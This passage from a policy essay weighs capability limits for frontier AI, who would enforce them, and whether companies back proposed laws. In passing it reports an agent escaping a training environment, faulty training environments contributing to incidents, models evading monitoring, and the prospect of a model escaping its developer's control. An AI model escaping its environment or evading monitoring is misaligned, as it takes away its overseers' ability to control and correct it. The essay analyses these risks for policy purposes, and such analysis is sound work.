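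A company could also cheat by changing how it trained a model to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. If only pretraining were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

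Kaplan would keep loss but also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but a limit based on several of them would be harder to agree on and to check. OpenAI measured loss on private code, so even a limit based on loss alone would first require a common set of texts that no company had used in training, so that their results could be compared.

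### Who would enforce the limits

Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check that companies obeyed it, or explain what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the post as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

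That is a little harsh, because OpenAI has published figures that help its competitors, and by its own account it halted both training and tests of its strongest models in September, when an agent got out of a training environment. But OpenAI also says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules are needed to stop careful companies from falling behind. If breaking those rules carried no penalty, careful companies would still face that risk.

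Pachocki seems to accept this. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that in September he called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Auditors could measure loss if they had the model and a secret set of test texts, but they would first have to know the model existed. The voluntary accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors but sets no limit on capabilities. If the companies tried to punish each other, they could face challenges under competition law. Enforcement would probably need inspectors with a legal right to enter the companies, and a government willing to act on what they found.

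### What companies do better than governments, and what they do worse

The best argument for relying on companies is that they can act faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. OpenAI stopped risky research immediately after the Hugging Face attack. A regulator would first have needed to hear about the attack, establish what had happened and find a legal power to use.

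Companies also have the expertise. OpenAI's staff can inspect a model's internal activity during training, whereas even the British AI Security Institute learns nothing about that stage. A company can also revise its rules as it learns, faster than a legislature could. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

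But a company can use the same flexibility to drop a commitment that has become expensive, and is most likely to do so when competition is strongest. Investors add to the pressure, and Anthropic has now sold shares to the public. Employees at the frontier companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A pause delays revenue, and these companies need a great deal of money to train their next models. Managers who fear a catastrophe might accept the loss once or twice, but they would find it harder to explain to shareholders if a rival kept releasing models and nothing went wrong.

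Outsiders also have trouble checking whether restraint is real. Anthropic gave METR extensive access in October 2026 to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, out of a fair concern that it could help other developers move faster. METR did see that evidence, so this was more than a self-assessment by the company. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to see it, and everyone else has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could examine the same evidence without publishing it and without needing the company's permission.

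### Do the companies support the laws on offer?

The companies have called for regulation but have not consistently supported the stronger bills. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the mild Illinois law, but neither supported SB 1047 as first drafted. Brockman, who signed the November post on limits, has also donated to Leading the Future, which campaigned against a co-author of New York's RAISE Act.

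Both companies have written their own proposals for federal law. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Like OpenAI's proposal, the draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

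The MONITOR Act would require a developer to wait for approval, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the developer proceed unless the government could prove its case. The government would usually fail to prove it, because nobody has a reliable test for loss of control. It would probably have failed in June with Fable 5, when its evidence was a disputed report about the safeguards.

Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, since some people already suspected the government of singling it out in June. A president who could block models without going to court might use that power to punish a company he disliked. But a court could guard against that abuse without requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. Congress could let a judge temporarily halt a model on evidence that it had already escaped its developer's control, and give the developer a quick chance to reply.
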